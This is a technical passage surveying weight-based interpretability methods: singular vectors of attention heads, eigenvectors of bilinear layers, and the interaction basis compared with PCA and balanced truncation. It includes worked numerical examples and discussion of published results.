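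In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) started from the scores on particular prompts. For each pair of tokens, they computed all 64 terms of the score and discarded the largest set of terms that summed to zero or less. For example, if the terms were 9, 4, 3, −1 and −2, the last three would cancel and the first two would remain. In GPT-2 small, usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three. This was also true of ordinary text unrelated to the task.

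The number of channels a head used fitted its function. A head that attends to the previous token mainly used one channel, while a head that looks for identical tokens used many, as expected if it has to compare whole vectors. The selected channels were not simply those with the highest gain. When Franco and Crovella removed the part of an earlier head's output along the selected channels, the model nearly always did worse on the task, and when they doubled that part, it did better. As a control, they made the same changes along randomly chosen unselected channels of the same head. This shows that the selection matters, but not that singular vectors are better than some other set of perpendicular axes. The selection also ignores large negative terms, which Franco and Crovella found important for keeping a head from attending.

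A later version of the method, in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), accounts for softmax directly. It looks for the smallest set of signals whose removal would stop a head from attending to a token. Each signal is the output of one earlier component along one singular vector. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the traced circuit shrank from 639 connections to 154. The paper also extends the method to models that encode word order by rotating queries and keys, a rotation that earlier work had found hard to fit into a single Ω. The extended method rotates the residual stream vectors first and leaves Ω unchanged.

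They then had a language model describe each signal from the texts that activated it most, and tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random texts. The descriptions passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. Passing means only that a description does better than chance. Gemma is the largest of the three models and had the lowest pass rate, so the GPT-2 result may not generalise.

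### Learned masks in *Beyond Components*

In *Beyond Components*, Areeb Ahmad, Abhinav Joshi and Ashutosh Modi study how few singular directions GPT-2 small needs for a whole task. They decompose Ω and W_OW_V for every head, and the input and output matrices of every MLP. To include the biases, they append a 1 to each activation vector and add the biases to the matrix as an extra row. They then give each singular direction a mask m between 0 and 1.

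Reducing a mask doesn't simply delete the direction. For every matrix except Ω, the direction receives a mixture of two inputs,

m x + (1 − m) x′,

where x comes from the prompt and x′ from a slightly altered prompt with a different correct answer. At m = 0, the direction still writes to the stream, but what it writes reflects the wrong prompt. For Ω, which has no such replacement, a mask of zero removes the channel.

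Ahmad and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and train the masks to minimise

KL(original, masked) + λ · (sum of the masks).

The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions differ from the original's, and the second penalises every direction that stays switched on. They used two tasks besides indirect object identification. In one, the model completes "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with a pronoun, and in the other it completes "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year.

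| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy with masks | Accuracy of full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Later year | 95.2% | not reported | not reported | 0.33 |

Keeping about 3% of the directions preserves nearly all of the accuracy on pronouns, which is a strong result. The loss is larger on indirect objects, and on years the exact-match rate is only a third. A different year isn't necessarily wrong, since many would be correct, but that rate doesn't support the paper's conclusion that removing the other directions has minimal impact. The learned selections stayed closer to the original model than selections made by gain or at random. The directions come from the weights alone, but choosing among them took 1,000 to 2,000 training prompts per task.

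Several directions in a single head seemed to have different functions. In head 9.6, a mover head, the direction with the highest gain responded to the first token of the prompt 20 to 25 times as strongly as to later ones. As in the token lists, the top direction encodes something widespread. The seventh direction separated people's names from verbs such as "went" and "gave", and the twenty-eighth responded to names, often more strongly at their first mention. These labels are based on scores for prompts that contain few other kinds of word, so they may be too narrow or too broad for ordinary text.

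Two directions that promote feminine pronouns provide the clearest case against relying on token lists, because their lists look alike but only one direction distinguishes prompts where the right answer is "he" from those where it is "she". The direction in head 11.7 has a gain of 22.07 and the top tokens "herself", "Her" and "her". Its average activation was nearly the same for "he" prompts (0.755) and "she" prompts (0.774), and its learned mask was almost zero. The direction in head 10.9 has a gain of only 9.15, but its activation averaged −0.273 for "he" prompts and 0.652 for "she" prompts, and its learned mask was 1.

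The first direction may still push every prediction towards feminine pronouns by a constant amount, which would not change if its input were replaced with that of an altered prompt. Its near-zero mask shows that it carries no information about which pronoun is right. Redundancy can also produce a low mask. In head 9.1, one direction favoured the crucial year token in 90.9% of prompts but had a mask close to zero, probably because other directions in the same head already had the same effect.

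To test for causation, Ahmad and colleagues replaced activations along the gender-associated directions with the averages for the opposite pronoun. They then amplified the change by various factors and counted how many predictions flipped.

| Amplification | "he" flipped to "she" | "she" flipped to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

They added the change to the residual stream just before the unembedding, where a vector that promotes "she" must raise the score of "she". A large enough multiple will therefore flip the prediction whether or not the model normally relies on that vector. The first row is the informative one because it uses differences of natural size, which turn most "he" predictions into "she" but rarely do the reverse. So the directions influence the pronoun, but the near-perfect control that the paper reports depends on amplification.

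### When singular vectors match features

These experiments don't explain why a singular vector should match a feature. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied this question in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, using a small model whose features they could observe directly. Each token is a sum of feature vectors, and a single attention head has to attend from a destination token to a source token when the destination contains one particular feature and the source contains another.

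They proved that training gives such a head exactly one channel. Its left singular vector points along S⁻¹a, where a is the vector of the destination feature and S is the sum of wwᵀ over the vectors w of all features that can occur at the destination. In the earlier example of two features written along (1, 0) and (1, 1), S has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and S⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The singular vector for the first feature therefore points along (1, −1), which is that feature's reading direction. In this setting, the SVD finds reading directions, which coincide with the writing directions if the features spread evenly over the space.

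Singular vectors are perpendicular, so they can't match several overlapping features at once. But in a model with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, training moved the 40 relevant features until they were nearly perpendicular to the rest and to one another, and each matched its own singular vector. It helped that the 20 pairs had different target scores, which kept the singular values apart, and that no other head used the same space. In GPT-2 small, 144 heads share one residual stream, and training may not be able to make the relevant features perpendicular for every head.

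### Bilinear layers and their eigenvectors

Attention scores have an exact decomposition because Ω multiplies two vectors with no nonlinear function in between. An ordinary MLP does have one. Many current models use a gated MLP, which computes (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and then applies an output matrix P. A bilinear layer leaves out σ:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

If wₐ and vₐ are the a-th rows of W and V, the a-th neuron is

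gₐ(x) = (wₐ · x)(vₐ · x) = xᵀ(wₐvₐᵀ)x.

This has the form of an attention score with the same vector on both sides. Now choose an output direction u. The layer's output along u is a weighted sum of neurons, with weights c = Pᵀu, so it equals

xᵀBx, with B = c₁w₁v₁ᵀ + c₂w₂v₂ᵀ + …

Since xᵀBx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀBᵀx. Replacing B with the average Q = (B + Bᵀ)/2 therefore changes nothing, and Q is symmetric. Every real symmetric matrix has perpendicular unit eigenvectors eᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ, which gives

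xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

The eigenvectors are reading directions, and each term in the output along u depends on the input's component along only one of them. Terms with positive eigenvalues can only raise this output, and terms with negative eigenvalues can only lower it.

For a 2 × 2 example, let both rows of W be (1, 0), let the rows of V be (0, 1) and (1, 0), and let P be the identity. The two neurons then compute x₁x₂ and x₁². For u = (4, 3), the output is

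3x₁² + 4x₁x₂,

and Q has rows (3, 2) and (2, 0). Its eigenvalues are 4 and −1, with eigenvectors (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5, so the output can also be written as

(4/5)(2x₁ + x₂)² − (1/5)(x₁ − 2x₂)².

Each output direction u has its own set of perpendicular eigenvectors, so the layer has no single basis. For u = (0, 1), the output is x₁², and the only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is (1, 0). For u = (1, 0), the output is x₁x₂, and the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues ½ and −½.

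### Eigenvectors in image classifiers

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained small networks with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits. They used each digit's unembedding vector as u, so the calculation needed only weights. A few of the 512 eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. For the digit 5, the first two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues detected the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different places, and the next two detected the lower part of the digit.

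In a shorter paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) classified images of digits using only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1% of accuracy. The top eigenvectors were also similar across separately trained networks of the same size, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

Interpreting a single eigenvector can still be misleading. In the shorter paper, the three images with the highest activation on the first positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. A negative eigenvector that detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image probably cancels the error. Squaring adds another ambiguity, because an image can produce the same activation by matching either the positive or the negative parts of an eigenvector.

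Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a task with a known answer. The network had to label an image "true" if it resembled either a hidden picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. One eigenvalue dominated, and its eigenvector showed the hidden picture. The task suits the method unusually well, because a squared dot product is the same for an image and its negative. In another test, they used the eigenvectors to build patterns that, when added to images of other digits, made the network mistake them for a 3. The patterns reduced accuracy more than scrambled versions did, so the network's decisions depend on these directions.

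### Eigenvectors in language models

In a deep language model, the unembedding is a poor source of output directions for the middle layers. Pearce and colleagues instead trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of bilinear MLPs and used each feature's reading direction as u. They tested models with 6, 12 and 16 layers and up to 335 million parameters.

For inputs that activated a feature, the contribution of its top eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activation. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. When a feature is active, the layer's effect on it therefore depends mostly on a few input directions. Correlations were generally lower when the feature was inactive.

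The researchers hand-picked one example, a feature for negated bad words. It activates on "not" in a negative context and promotes words such as "good" and "safe". The two eigenvalues that stood out were 0.62 and −0.66, close to the equal and opposite pair that the product x₁x₂ would give. Suppose x₁ stands for negative sentiment and x₂ for negation. Negative sentiment alone, x = (1, 0), adds ¼ through one eigenvector and subtracts ¼ through the other, for a total of zero. When both are present, x = (1, 1), the first eigenvector contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing. The weights therefore show how the layer acts as an AND gate for negative sentiment and negation.

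However, the eigenvectors in this example are the sum and difference of the sentiment and negation directions. The same is true for any product of two perpendicular features. The decomposition describes the computation exactly, but its axes mix the two inputs. To recognise the AND gate, Pearce and colleagues needed separate features for the layer's inputs, which they also took from a sparse autoencoder.

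### What depends on the output direction

The quality of u affects the results. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same layer, each for twice as long as the one before, and repeated the comparison with two eigenvectors. The average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoders' reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The bilinear layer was identical each time, so the difference came entirely from the output directions. Because these directions come from the autoencoders, the language results still depend on data, about 150 million training tokens in the main experiments.

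Flattening the weights for all outputs into one matrix and taking its SVD gives directions without needing u. In the digit classifier, the most important output direction found this way separated digits with a strong vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from those with a strong horizontal one, mainly 5. Pearce and colleagues found these directions no easier to interpret than the ones for individual digits. One can also work backwards from the unembedding, using each eigenvector as the output direction for the previous layer, but the number of directions grows exponentially with depth, and the procedure applies only to networks without attention.

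### What depends on the architecture

The exact decomposition exists only because the layer has no activation function σ. In an ordinary MLP, the effect of a direction changes with the input, so no fixed Q describes the layer. The method doesn't work on the network supplied with the original puzzle, so the network with the hidden picture was a new bilinear one.

Small models perform only slightly worse with bilinear layers. In six-layer models trained on the same amount of text, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, the usual gated version. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) extends the approach to attention and cites several studies in which such models perform about as well as standard transformers on language tasks.

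A larger obstacle is that deployed models still use nonlinear gates by default, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes. The paper concludes that anyone who wants a bilinear layer must train a model from scratch. Pearce and colleagues offer some evidence against that conclusion. They gradually removed the gate's nonlinearity σ from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, during 400 million tokens of further training. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained for as long without the change. Conversion therefore looks feasible, but the converted model's eigenvectors describe that model and may not describe what the original computes.

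*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) trains an autoencoder with quadratic features on a language model's activations, without changing the model. Each feature's eigenvectors are still exact, but they come from the autoencoder's weights and describe how the activations vary, not what later layers respond to.

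## The interaction basis: combining variance with sensitivity

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq and colleagues propose the interaction basis, a set of coordinates that accounts for both how much activations vary along a direction and how much that direction affects the network's output. They arrived at it by asking which changes to the weights leave the network's function the same. Their method averages over inputs because ordinary MLPs have no exact decomposition like those of attention scores and bilinear layers.

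### Which weights can change freely

Let θ* be the trained parameters and y(x, θ) the output for input x when the parameters are θ. The behavioural loss is

L(θ) = average over x of ‖y(x, θ) − y(x, θ*)‖².

The behavioural loss is zero only if the changed network gives the same output as the original for every input in the sample. The training loss would be a poor substitute because two networks that make different mistakes can have the same average loss. Training also usually stops before it reaches an exact minimum, whereas θ* always minimises the behavioural loss.

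A small change δ to the parameters changes the output by about Aδ, where A holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. Near θ*, therefore,

L(θ* + δ) ≈ δᵀHδ, with H = average over x of AᵀA.

Apart from a factor of 2, H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the behavioural loss. If Hδ = 0, then to a first approximation, moving the parameters along δ does not change the output.

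The Hessian can overstate this freedom. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a loss w₁²w₂² with two parameters. At (0, 0) every second derivative is zero, so both parameters look free. Changing either one alone leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. In singular learning theory, the statistical theory behind their approach, this loss has one effective parameter rather than none.

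### Two independence assumptions

Consider a layer whose activations f reach the next neurons as p = Wf. Changing W by kgᵀ, where k and g are vectors, changes p by (g · f)k. If B is the Jacobian from p to the final output, the output changes by about (g · f)Bk, so

L ≈ average over x of (g · f)² ‖Bk‖².

The first factor depends on the activations and the second on the gradients. The whole Hessian has this structure. Its entry for the weights W_ij and W′_i′j′, which may belong to different layers, is the average over x of

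f_j f′_j′ (b_i · b′_i′),

where b_i holds the derivatives of the output with respect to p_i. Bushnaq and colleagues then make two assumptions:

1. Activations and gradients are independent enough to average separately.
2. Entries that link weights in different layers are small enough to ignore.

The loss from changing W by kgᵀ then becomes

L ≈ (gᵀGg)(kᵀKk), with G = average of ffᵀ and K = average of BᵀB.

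G describes the layer's own activations, but K describes p. To bring both into the same space, they extend the derivatives back through W. The Jacobian from f to the output is J = BW, which gives the sensitivity matrix

M = average of JᵀJ = WᵀKW.

For a unit vector v, vᵀGv is the average square of v · f, and vᵀMv is the average squared change in the output, to first order, when f moves by one unit along v.

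The first assumption can fail badly. Suppose g · f is 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, while ‖Bk‖ is 0 on the first half and 1 on the second. The average of the product is 0, so the weight change is free, but the product of the averages is ½ × ½ = ¼. ReLU networks can produce such patterns because a neuron's gradient is zero whenever the neuron is off. Averaging separately can therefore miss free directions, but it can't label a direction free when it isn't, because if either average is zero, the average of the product is zero too.

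### Evidence on the assumptions

Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, studied both simplifications as a way to speed up training. They call separate averaging a major approximation and do not expect it to become exact under any realistic assumptions, although it captured the coarse structure of the matrix in a small digit classifier. Their evidence for the second simplification concerns the inverse of the matrix, which their training method needs. The large entries of the inverse mostly linked weights in the same layer or adjacent ones, but the matrix itself showed no such pattern. This evidence only weakly supports the interaction basis, which requires the eigenvectors of the Hessian to stay within single layers.

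*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) measures how much error each simplification adds when the approximate Hessian is inverted, using small networks that classify images of digits. In an eight-layer network, separate averaging caused about 85% of the total error, with roughly 58% of the total coming from wrong eigenvalues and 27% from wrong eigenvectors. Wrong eigenvectors are the greater concern for a method that chooses directions. Ignoring the links between layers caused about 13% of the error, compared with 7% in a one-layer network. If this share keeps growing with depth, ignoring these links could be worse in large models, but the paper did not test transformers.

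An experiment on a larger model provides indirect evidence. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, applied the same factoring to OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They diagonalised the activation and gradient matrices separately, which splits W into pieces of the form kgᵀ, and removed the pieces with the lowest estimated curvature from three layers. The model's exact recitation of memorised passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Its scores were 95% to 106% of their original values on logical reasoning, but only 66% to 74% on mathematics.

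So the factored Hessian separates different kinds of computation in a model of this size. The gradients may not have been needed, because cutting small singular values from the weights, which uses no gradients, reduced recitation to 3.0%. The results are also evidence against treating low-curvature directions as noise, because a direction that matters for one memorised passage contributes little to curvature averaged over millions of tokens.

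### Directions without variance or effect

If Gv = 0, then v · f is zero for every input in the sample, because vᵀGv is the average of (v · f)². Adding any multiple of vᵀ to any row of W therefore leaves Wf exactly unchanged on the sample. For example, if two neurons always have equal activations, the direction (1, −1) has zero variance. If the next layer has 3,072 neurons, each such direction gives 3,072 free parameters, one for each row of W.

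If Mv = 0, then Jv is zero for every input, so moving f along v has no first-order effect on the output. This happens along (1, −1) if the next layer uses only the sum of the two neurons, or along any v that W preserves if later layers don't use the result. Moving along v may still change the output, however. For example, if the output is p² and p is 0 for every input, the first derivative is always zero, but any change to p changes the output.

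The vector v therefore serves as a reading direction for G, which measures whether v · f ever differs from zero, and as a writing direction for M, which measures whether adding v to the activations changes anything later.

Real networks rarely have eigenvalues of exactly zero, so researchers must choose a cutoff and ignore directions whose eigenvalues fall below it. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this choice as an open problem and suggest that it should depend on the question being studied. For instance, when comparing networks trained from different random seeds, one could base the cutoff on how much their outputs differ.

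The Hessian argument shows which directions to discard, but not which axes to use for the rest. The eigenvectors of G would be enough to remove the directions without variance, and the eigenvectors of M would be enough to remove those without effect. Bushnaq and colleagues make the further choice to use one basis that diagonalises both, partly because they hope it will disentangle the interactions between layers.

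### Diagonalising both matrices

A rotation alone can't usually diagonalise G and M together. It can do so only if GM = MG. The construction therefore also stretches the axes:

1. **Whiten.** Write G = UDUᵀ, with orthonormal eigenvectors in the columns of U and eigenvalues on the diagonal of D. Drop the directions with zero eigenvalues and set f̃ = D^(−1/2)Uᵀf. The Gram matrix of f̃ is the identity.
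2. **Diagonalise.** In the new coordinates, the sensitivity matrix is M̃ = D^(1/2)UᵀMUD^(1/2). Write it as VΛVᵀ and set z = Vᵀf̃. Rotating the identity matrix leaves it unchanged, so the Gram matrix of z is still the identity, while its sensitivity matrix is Λ.
3. **Rescale.** Drop the coordinates with λᵢ = 0 and multiply each remaining zᵢ by a power of λᵢ.

The first step is PCA with rescaled axes, except that the theory paper doesn't subtract the mean of the activations, while the later version in *The Local Interaction Basis* does. Each λᵢ is a coordinate's average square multiplied by its sensitivity. The last step cannot change this product, because stretching a coordinate increases its average square and reduces its sensitivity by the same factor.

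The two papers define the same directions but print different scalings for them. The main text of the theory paper multiplies by λᵢ^(−1/2), which gives an average square of 1/λᵢ and a sensitivity of λᵢ². *The Local Interaction Basis* multiplies by λᵢ^(1/2), which gives an average square of λᵢ and a sensitivity of 1. The second scaling is probably the intended one, because it makes important coordinates larger, which is the paper's stated aim, and because the appendix of the theory paper also uses it.

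### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two dimensions, its activations have mean zero, and

G = diag(4, 1), M = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

The first axis has four times the variance of the second. Later layers are equally sensitive to the two axes, and most sensitive to moving along both at once. To whiten the activations, divide the first coordinate by 2, so that f̃ = (f₁/2, f₂). A unit step in f̃₁ is now a step of 2 in f₁, which gives

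M̃ = [[8, 2], [2, 2]].

Its eigenvalues are 5 ± √13, or about 8.61 and 1.39, and the first eigenvector is about (0.957, 0.290). The first coordinate is therefore

z₁ = 0.957(f₁/2) + 0.290f₂ = 0.479f₁ + 0.290f₂,

and its reading direction is (0.479, 0.290), about 31 degrees from the first axis. To find the writing direction, undo the whitening. Raising z₁ by one changes f by (2 × 0.957, 0.290) = (1.914, 0.290), which is only about 9 degrees from the first axis. The two vectors differ because the stretching makes the interaction basis non-perpendicular in the original space. Their dot product is 1, as it must be for z₁ to rise by exactly one.

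PCA would choose the first axis, and the top eigenvector of M is (1, 1)/√2, at 45 degrees. Both directions of z₁ lie between these two. To compare the choices, we can assume the later layers are linear and measure the mean squared error in the output when we keep one coordinate and set the other to zero. Setting both to zero would give an error of 10.

| Coordinate kept | Reading direction | Writing direction | Error in output |
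|---|---|---|---|
| First interaction coordinate | 31° | 9° | 1.39 |
| First PCA axis | 0° | 0° | 2 |
| Top eigenvector of M | 45° | 45° | 2.5 |

The error in the first row equals the discarded eigenvalue. PCA does not account for the extra sensitivity to the diagonal, and the eigenvector of M does not reflect that the activations vary mostly along the first axis.

### Invariance under a change of coordinates

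Unlike PCA and the gains of a weight matrix, the interaction basis gives the same coordinates if a layer holds Rf in place of f, for any invertible matrix R, and the next layer's weights become WR⁻¹. The new Gram matrix is

G′ = average of (Rf)(Rf)ᵀ = RGRᵀ.

The output stays the same, so the new Jacobian is JR⁻¹ and the new sensitivity matrix is

M′ = (R⁻¹)ᵀMR⁻¹.

Multiplying them gives

G′M′ = RGRᵀ(R⁻¹)ᵀMR⁻¹ = R(GM)R⁻¹,

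because Rᵀ(R⁻¹)ᵀ is the identity. GM and R(GM)R⁻¹ have the same eigenvalues, and these are the λ's from the construction.

The writing directions are the eigenvectors of GM. If GMw = λw, then G′M′(Rw) = λRw, so each writing direction w becomes Rw. The reading directions are the eigenvectors of MG, and each reading direction r becomes (R⁻¹)ᵀr. The coordinate's value, r · f, therefore stays the same after the change, apart from an arbitrary sign.

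The whitening step in the worked example is such a change, with R = diag(½, 1). Afterwards both axes have variance 1, so PCA no longer ranks one above the other, and the top eigenvector of M has moved from 45 degrees to about 17. The eigenvalues of GM are still 8.61 and 1.39.

The exception is when two λ's are equal. Any rotation within the plane spanned by their eigenvectors in the whitened space is then equally valid, as with equal singular values. For example, if G = diag(4, 1) and M = diag(¼, 1), then M̃ is the identity and the method has no preferred axes. Nearly equal eigenvalues make the axes sensitive to small errors in G and M.

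The invariance also doesn't cover how we measure changes in the output. Adding the same constant to every token's score doesn't change a language model's predictions, but it still counts as a change under the squared distance that defines M. Bushnaq and colleagues note that KL divergence, which compares the predicted probabilities, may suit language models better. Using it would weight the outputs differently in M and could change the directions.

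### Linear networks

If the later layers are linear, with output y = Wf, then J = W for every input and M = WᵀW. Writing the whitened weight matrix as W̃ = WUD^(1/2) gives

M̃ = W̃ᵀW̃,

so the columns of V are the right singular vectors of W̃ and the λ's are its squared singular values. The left singular vectors are the principal components of the output, because the output's Gram matrix is W̃W̃ᵀ. Each coordinate of the layer therefore affects exactly one principal component of the output.

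Bushnaq and colleagues prove that this continues through a deep linear network. Computing the basis amounts to an SVD of each whitened weight matrix in turn, and with the λ^(1/2) scaling every coordinate passes to the next layer unchanged. An SVD of the raw weights, as in the work on GPT-2, would give the same directions only in special cases, such as when the activations vary equally in every direction. So the basis depends on the inputs even in a linear network.

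When the function between the layers is nonlinear, diagonalising the average of JᵀJ does not make the individual Jacobians diagonal. Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim that the basis disentangles nonlinear layers in general.

### Balanced truncation in control theory

Control engineers had solved the same algebraic problem decades earlier. For a linear system with an internal state, the controllability Gramian measures how strongly inputs can move the state in each direction, and the observability Gramian measures how strongly each direction affects the output. Balanced truncation finds coordinates in which the two matrices are equal and diagonal, then drops the coordinates with the smallest diagonal entries. *A Balanced Truncation Primer* represents each Gramian as an ellipsoid and shows that the change of coordinates makes the two ellipsoids identical and aligns them with the axes.

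The diagonal entries, called Hankel singular values, are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the product of the two Gramians. Multiplying each zᵢ in the interaction basis by λᵢ^(1/4) would give this scaling, with the average square and sensitivity of each rescaled coordinate both equal to √λᵢ. For linear systems, the truncation error is at most twice the sum of the Hankel singular values dropped (*Model Reduction of Linear Dynamical Systems via Balancing for Bayesian Inference*, 2021).

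The closest match to G and M comes from fluid dynamics, where disturbances with little variance can grow and dominate a flow. Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, replace the Gramians with the average of xxᵀ over states x and the average of JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian from the state to future outputs. They show that these matrices transform under a change of coordinates the same way the Gramians do, and they use the method to simplify a jet simulation with 100,000 state variables.

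Two of their results apply directly to the interaction basis. Of all ways to project a layer onto r dimensions, keeping the r coordinates with the largest λ's minimises

trace of M(I − P)G(I − P)ᵀ,

where P is the projection, and the minimum is the sum of the discarded λ's. This is the error in the table above, so no other single coordinate could do better than 1.39. For nonlinear functions, the same sum bounds the mean squared error of the best prediction of the output from the retained coordinates, if the activations are Gaussian and the function is smooth. Transformer activations, with their few enormous coordinates, are far from Gaussian, so the bound may not hold for them.

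We can also conclude less about individual axes from the first result than it seems, because any invertible mixture of the r retained coordinates spans the same subspace and gives the same error. To single out particular axes, we also have to require that the first coordinate be the best single one, the first two the best pair, and so on. That is a good criterion for compression, but a network has no obvious reason to arrange its features in this order.

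Otto and colleagues also avoid computing G and M in full, which would take a lot of computation for a large state. They collect sample states in the columns of a matrix X and sample gradients in the columns of Y, then take the SVD of YᵀX. This needs only dot products between states and gradients. *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections* (2026) applies the method to rare events and finds that it gives better models than older forms of balancing when disturbances carry a system far from equilibrium.

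Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, computes the Gramians of a neural network separately for each input. In place of G, Moon uses BBᵀ, where B is the Jacobian from the network's input to its hidden neurons, so the matrix measures how easily a small change in the input moves each neuron. Moon reads the hidden state along the eigenvectors of the product of the two Gramians, in the same order as GM, but by the argument above those are writing directions. The matching reading directions are the eigenvectors of the product in the opposite order, and in the worked example they are about 23 degrees from the writing directions. Moon's tests cover only toy networks with a handful of neurons.

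### From free parameters to sparse interactions

Bushnaq and colleagues expect a description without free parameters to be easier to understand, partly because its variables should interact less. They prove a version of this for ReLU networks, using two kinds of freedom.

The first is linear dependence between activations. Suppose f₃ = f₁ + f₂ for every input. A neuron that computes w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ could then use

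(w₁ + w₃)f₁ + (w₂ + w₃)f₂

instead. After this change to every neuron in the next layer, f₃ has no connections to it.

The second kind comes from synchronised neurons, which are on for exactly the same inputs. Suppose two such neurons compute r(2f₁ + f₂) and r(f₁ + f₂), where r is 1 when they are on and 0 when they are off. Subtracting the second from the first gives rf₁, and subtracting the first from twice the second gives rf₂. In these coordinates, two of the four connections disappear.

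The paper's proof applies a separate ReLU to each new coordinate, which can give the wrong value. If f₁ = 1 and f₂ = −0.5, both neurons are on, but a ReLU would replace rf₂ = −0.5 with zero. Keeping r as a shared switch fixes this, but some of the interaction remains because r depends on both f₁ and f₂.

Repeating these steps through the network removes at least one interaction for each free parameter of the two kinds. This result does not cover the interaction basis, which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced separately because the construction is hard to extend to approximate dependence. The interaction basis does not account for synchronised neurons. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, they note that the SVD of a Jacobian gives the sparsest interactions for a single input, but that they have not proved this for a whole dataset.

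Neither the invariance nor the optimal truncation directly supports the conjecture that the coordinates will mean something to people. Bushnaq and colleagues' experiments favoured it in small networks but not in language models. The team suggests that avoiding the independence assumptions might require more directions than the layer has dimensions, which could connect the approach to superposition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* starts from the same point but looks for weight directions that are free on some inputs and not on others, because averaging over the whole dataset hides this kind of freedom.

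## The local interaction basis tested on four kinds of model

Measuring sensitivity at the final layer requires a Jacobian through the rest of the network, which takes a lot of compute. The local interaction basis (LIB) measures sensitivity only at the next layer. It still combines G with M, so a direction ranks highly only if the activations vary along it and the next layer responds to it. Bushnaq and colleagues computed LIB for two kinds of small network with simple tasks and for two language models, and compared it with PCA in each.

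### Working backwards from the last layer

The researchers choose which layers to include, usually ones close together. The algorithm then runs from the last of these layers to the first:

1. At the last layer, subtract the mean activation and rotate the axes to the principal components, without stretching them.
2. Go back one layer. Subtract the mean, rotate to the principal components, drop any with almost no variance and rescale the rest to a variance of 1.
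3. For every input, compute the Jacobian from these whitened activations to the finished coordinates of the next layer. Stack all the Jacobians into one tall matrix.
4. Use the right singular vectors of the tall matrix as the new axes. Drop those with singular values near zero, and scale each remaining coordinate in proportion to its singular value.
5. Return to step 2 for the layer before.

The tall matrix has nd′ rows and d columns, where n is the number of inputs, d is the number of dimensions in this layer and d′ is the number of coordinates in the next. Multiplying its transpose by the matrix and dividing by n gives the average of JᵀJ. Step 4 therefore performs the same diagonalisation as the original interaction basis, with the next layer in place of the output.

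Because the algorithm works backwards, LIB still takes some account of later layers. The next layer's coordinates already have a scale that reflects their importance, so a change in an unimportant one counts for little. Apart from dropped directions, the sensitivity matrix of layer l is

M_l = average of Jᵀ M_{l+1} J,

where J is the Jacobian from layer l to layer l + 1. The global version, which measures effects on the final layer directly, uses

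average of Jᵀ(BᵀB)J,

where B is the Jacobian from layer l + 1 to the final layer for the same input. LIB replaces BᵀB with a matrix averaged separately. It can therefore overrate a direction that affects the next layer only on inputs where later layers ignore the result. If everything after layer l + 1 is linear, B is the same for every input and the two versions agree.

### Adapting the method to transformers

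LIB assumes that each layer depends only on the one before, but in a transformer the residual stream also runs past every attention layer and MLP. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore join the stream and the activations of the attention layer or MLP into one vector, which leaves the computation unchanged. They also append a constant 1 to absorb the biases. Layer normalisation divides every coordinate by a quantity that depends on all of them, so each coordinate would appear to interact with every other. Bushnaq and colleagues store that quantity as a separate "variance feature" and exclude it from the change of basis.

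Attention makes the Jacobians expensive. A change at one token can affect the next layer at every later token, and a text of 1,024 tokens has about half a million such pairs. The sensitivity matrix needs only sums of products of derivatives, however, and random signs give an estimate of these. For two derivatives g₁ and g₂,

(±g₁ ± g₂)² = g₁² + g₂² ± 2g₁g₂,

and the last term averages to zero over random choices of sign. The team therefore takes the gradient of one randomly signed sum over tokens instead of a separate gradient for each token. For MLPs this is exact, because an MLP processes each token separately. For attention layers, they found the error small compared with the error from using a limited number of texts.

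### A step without a proof

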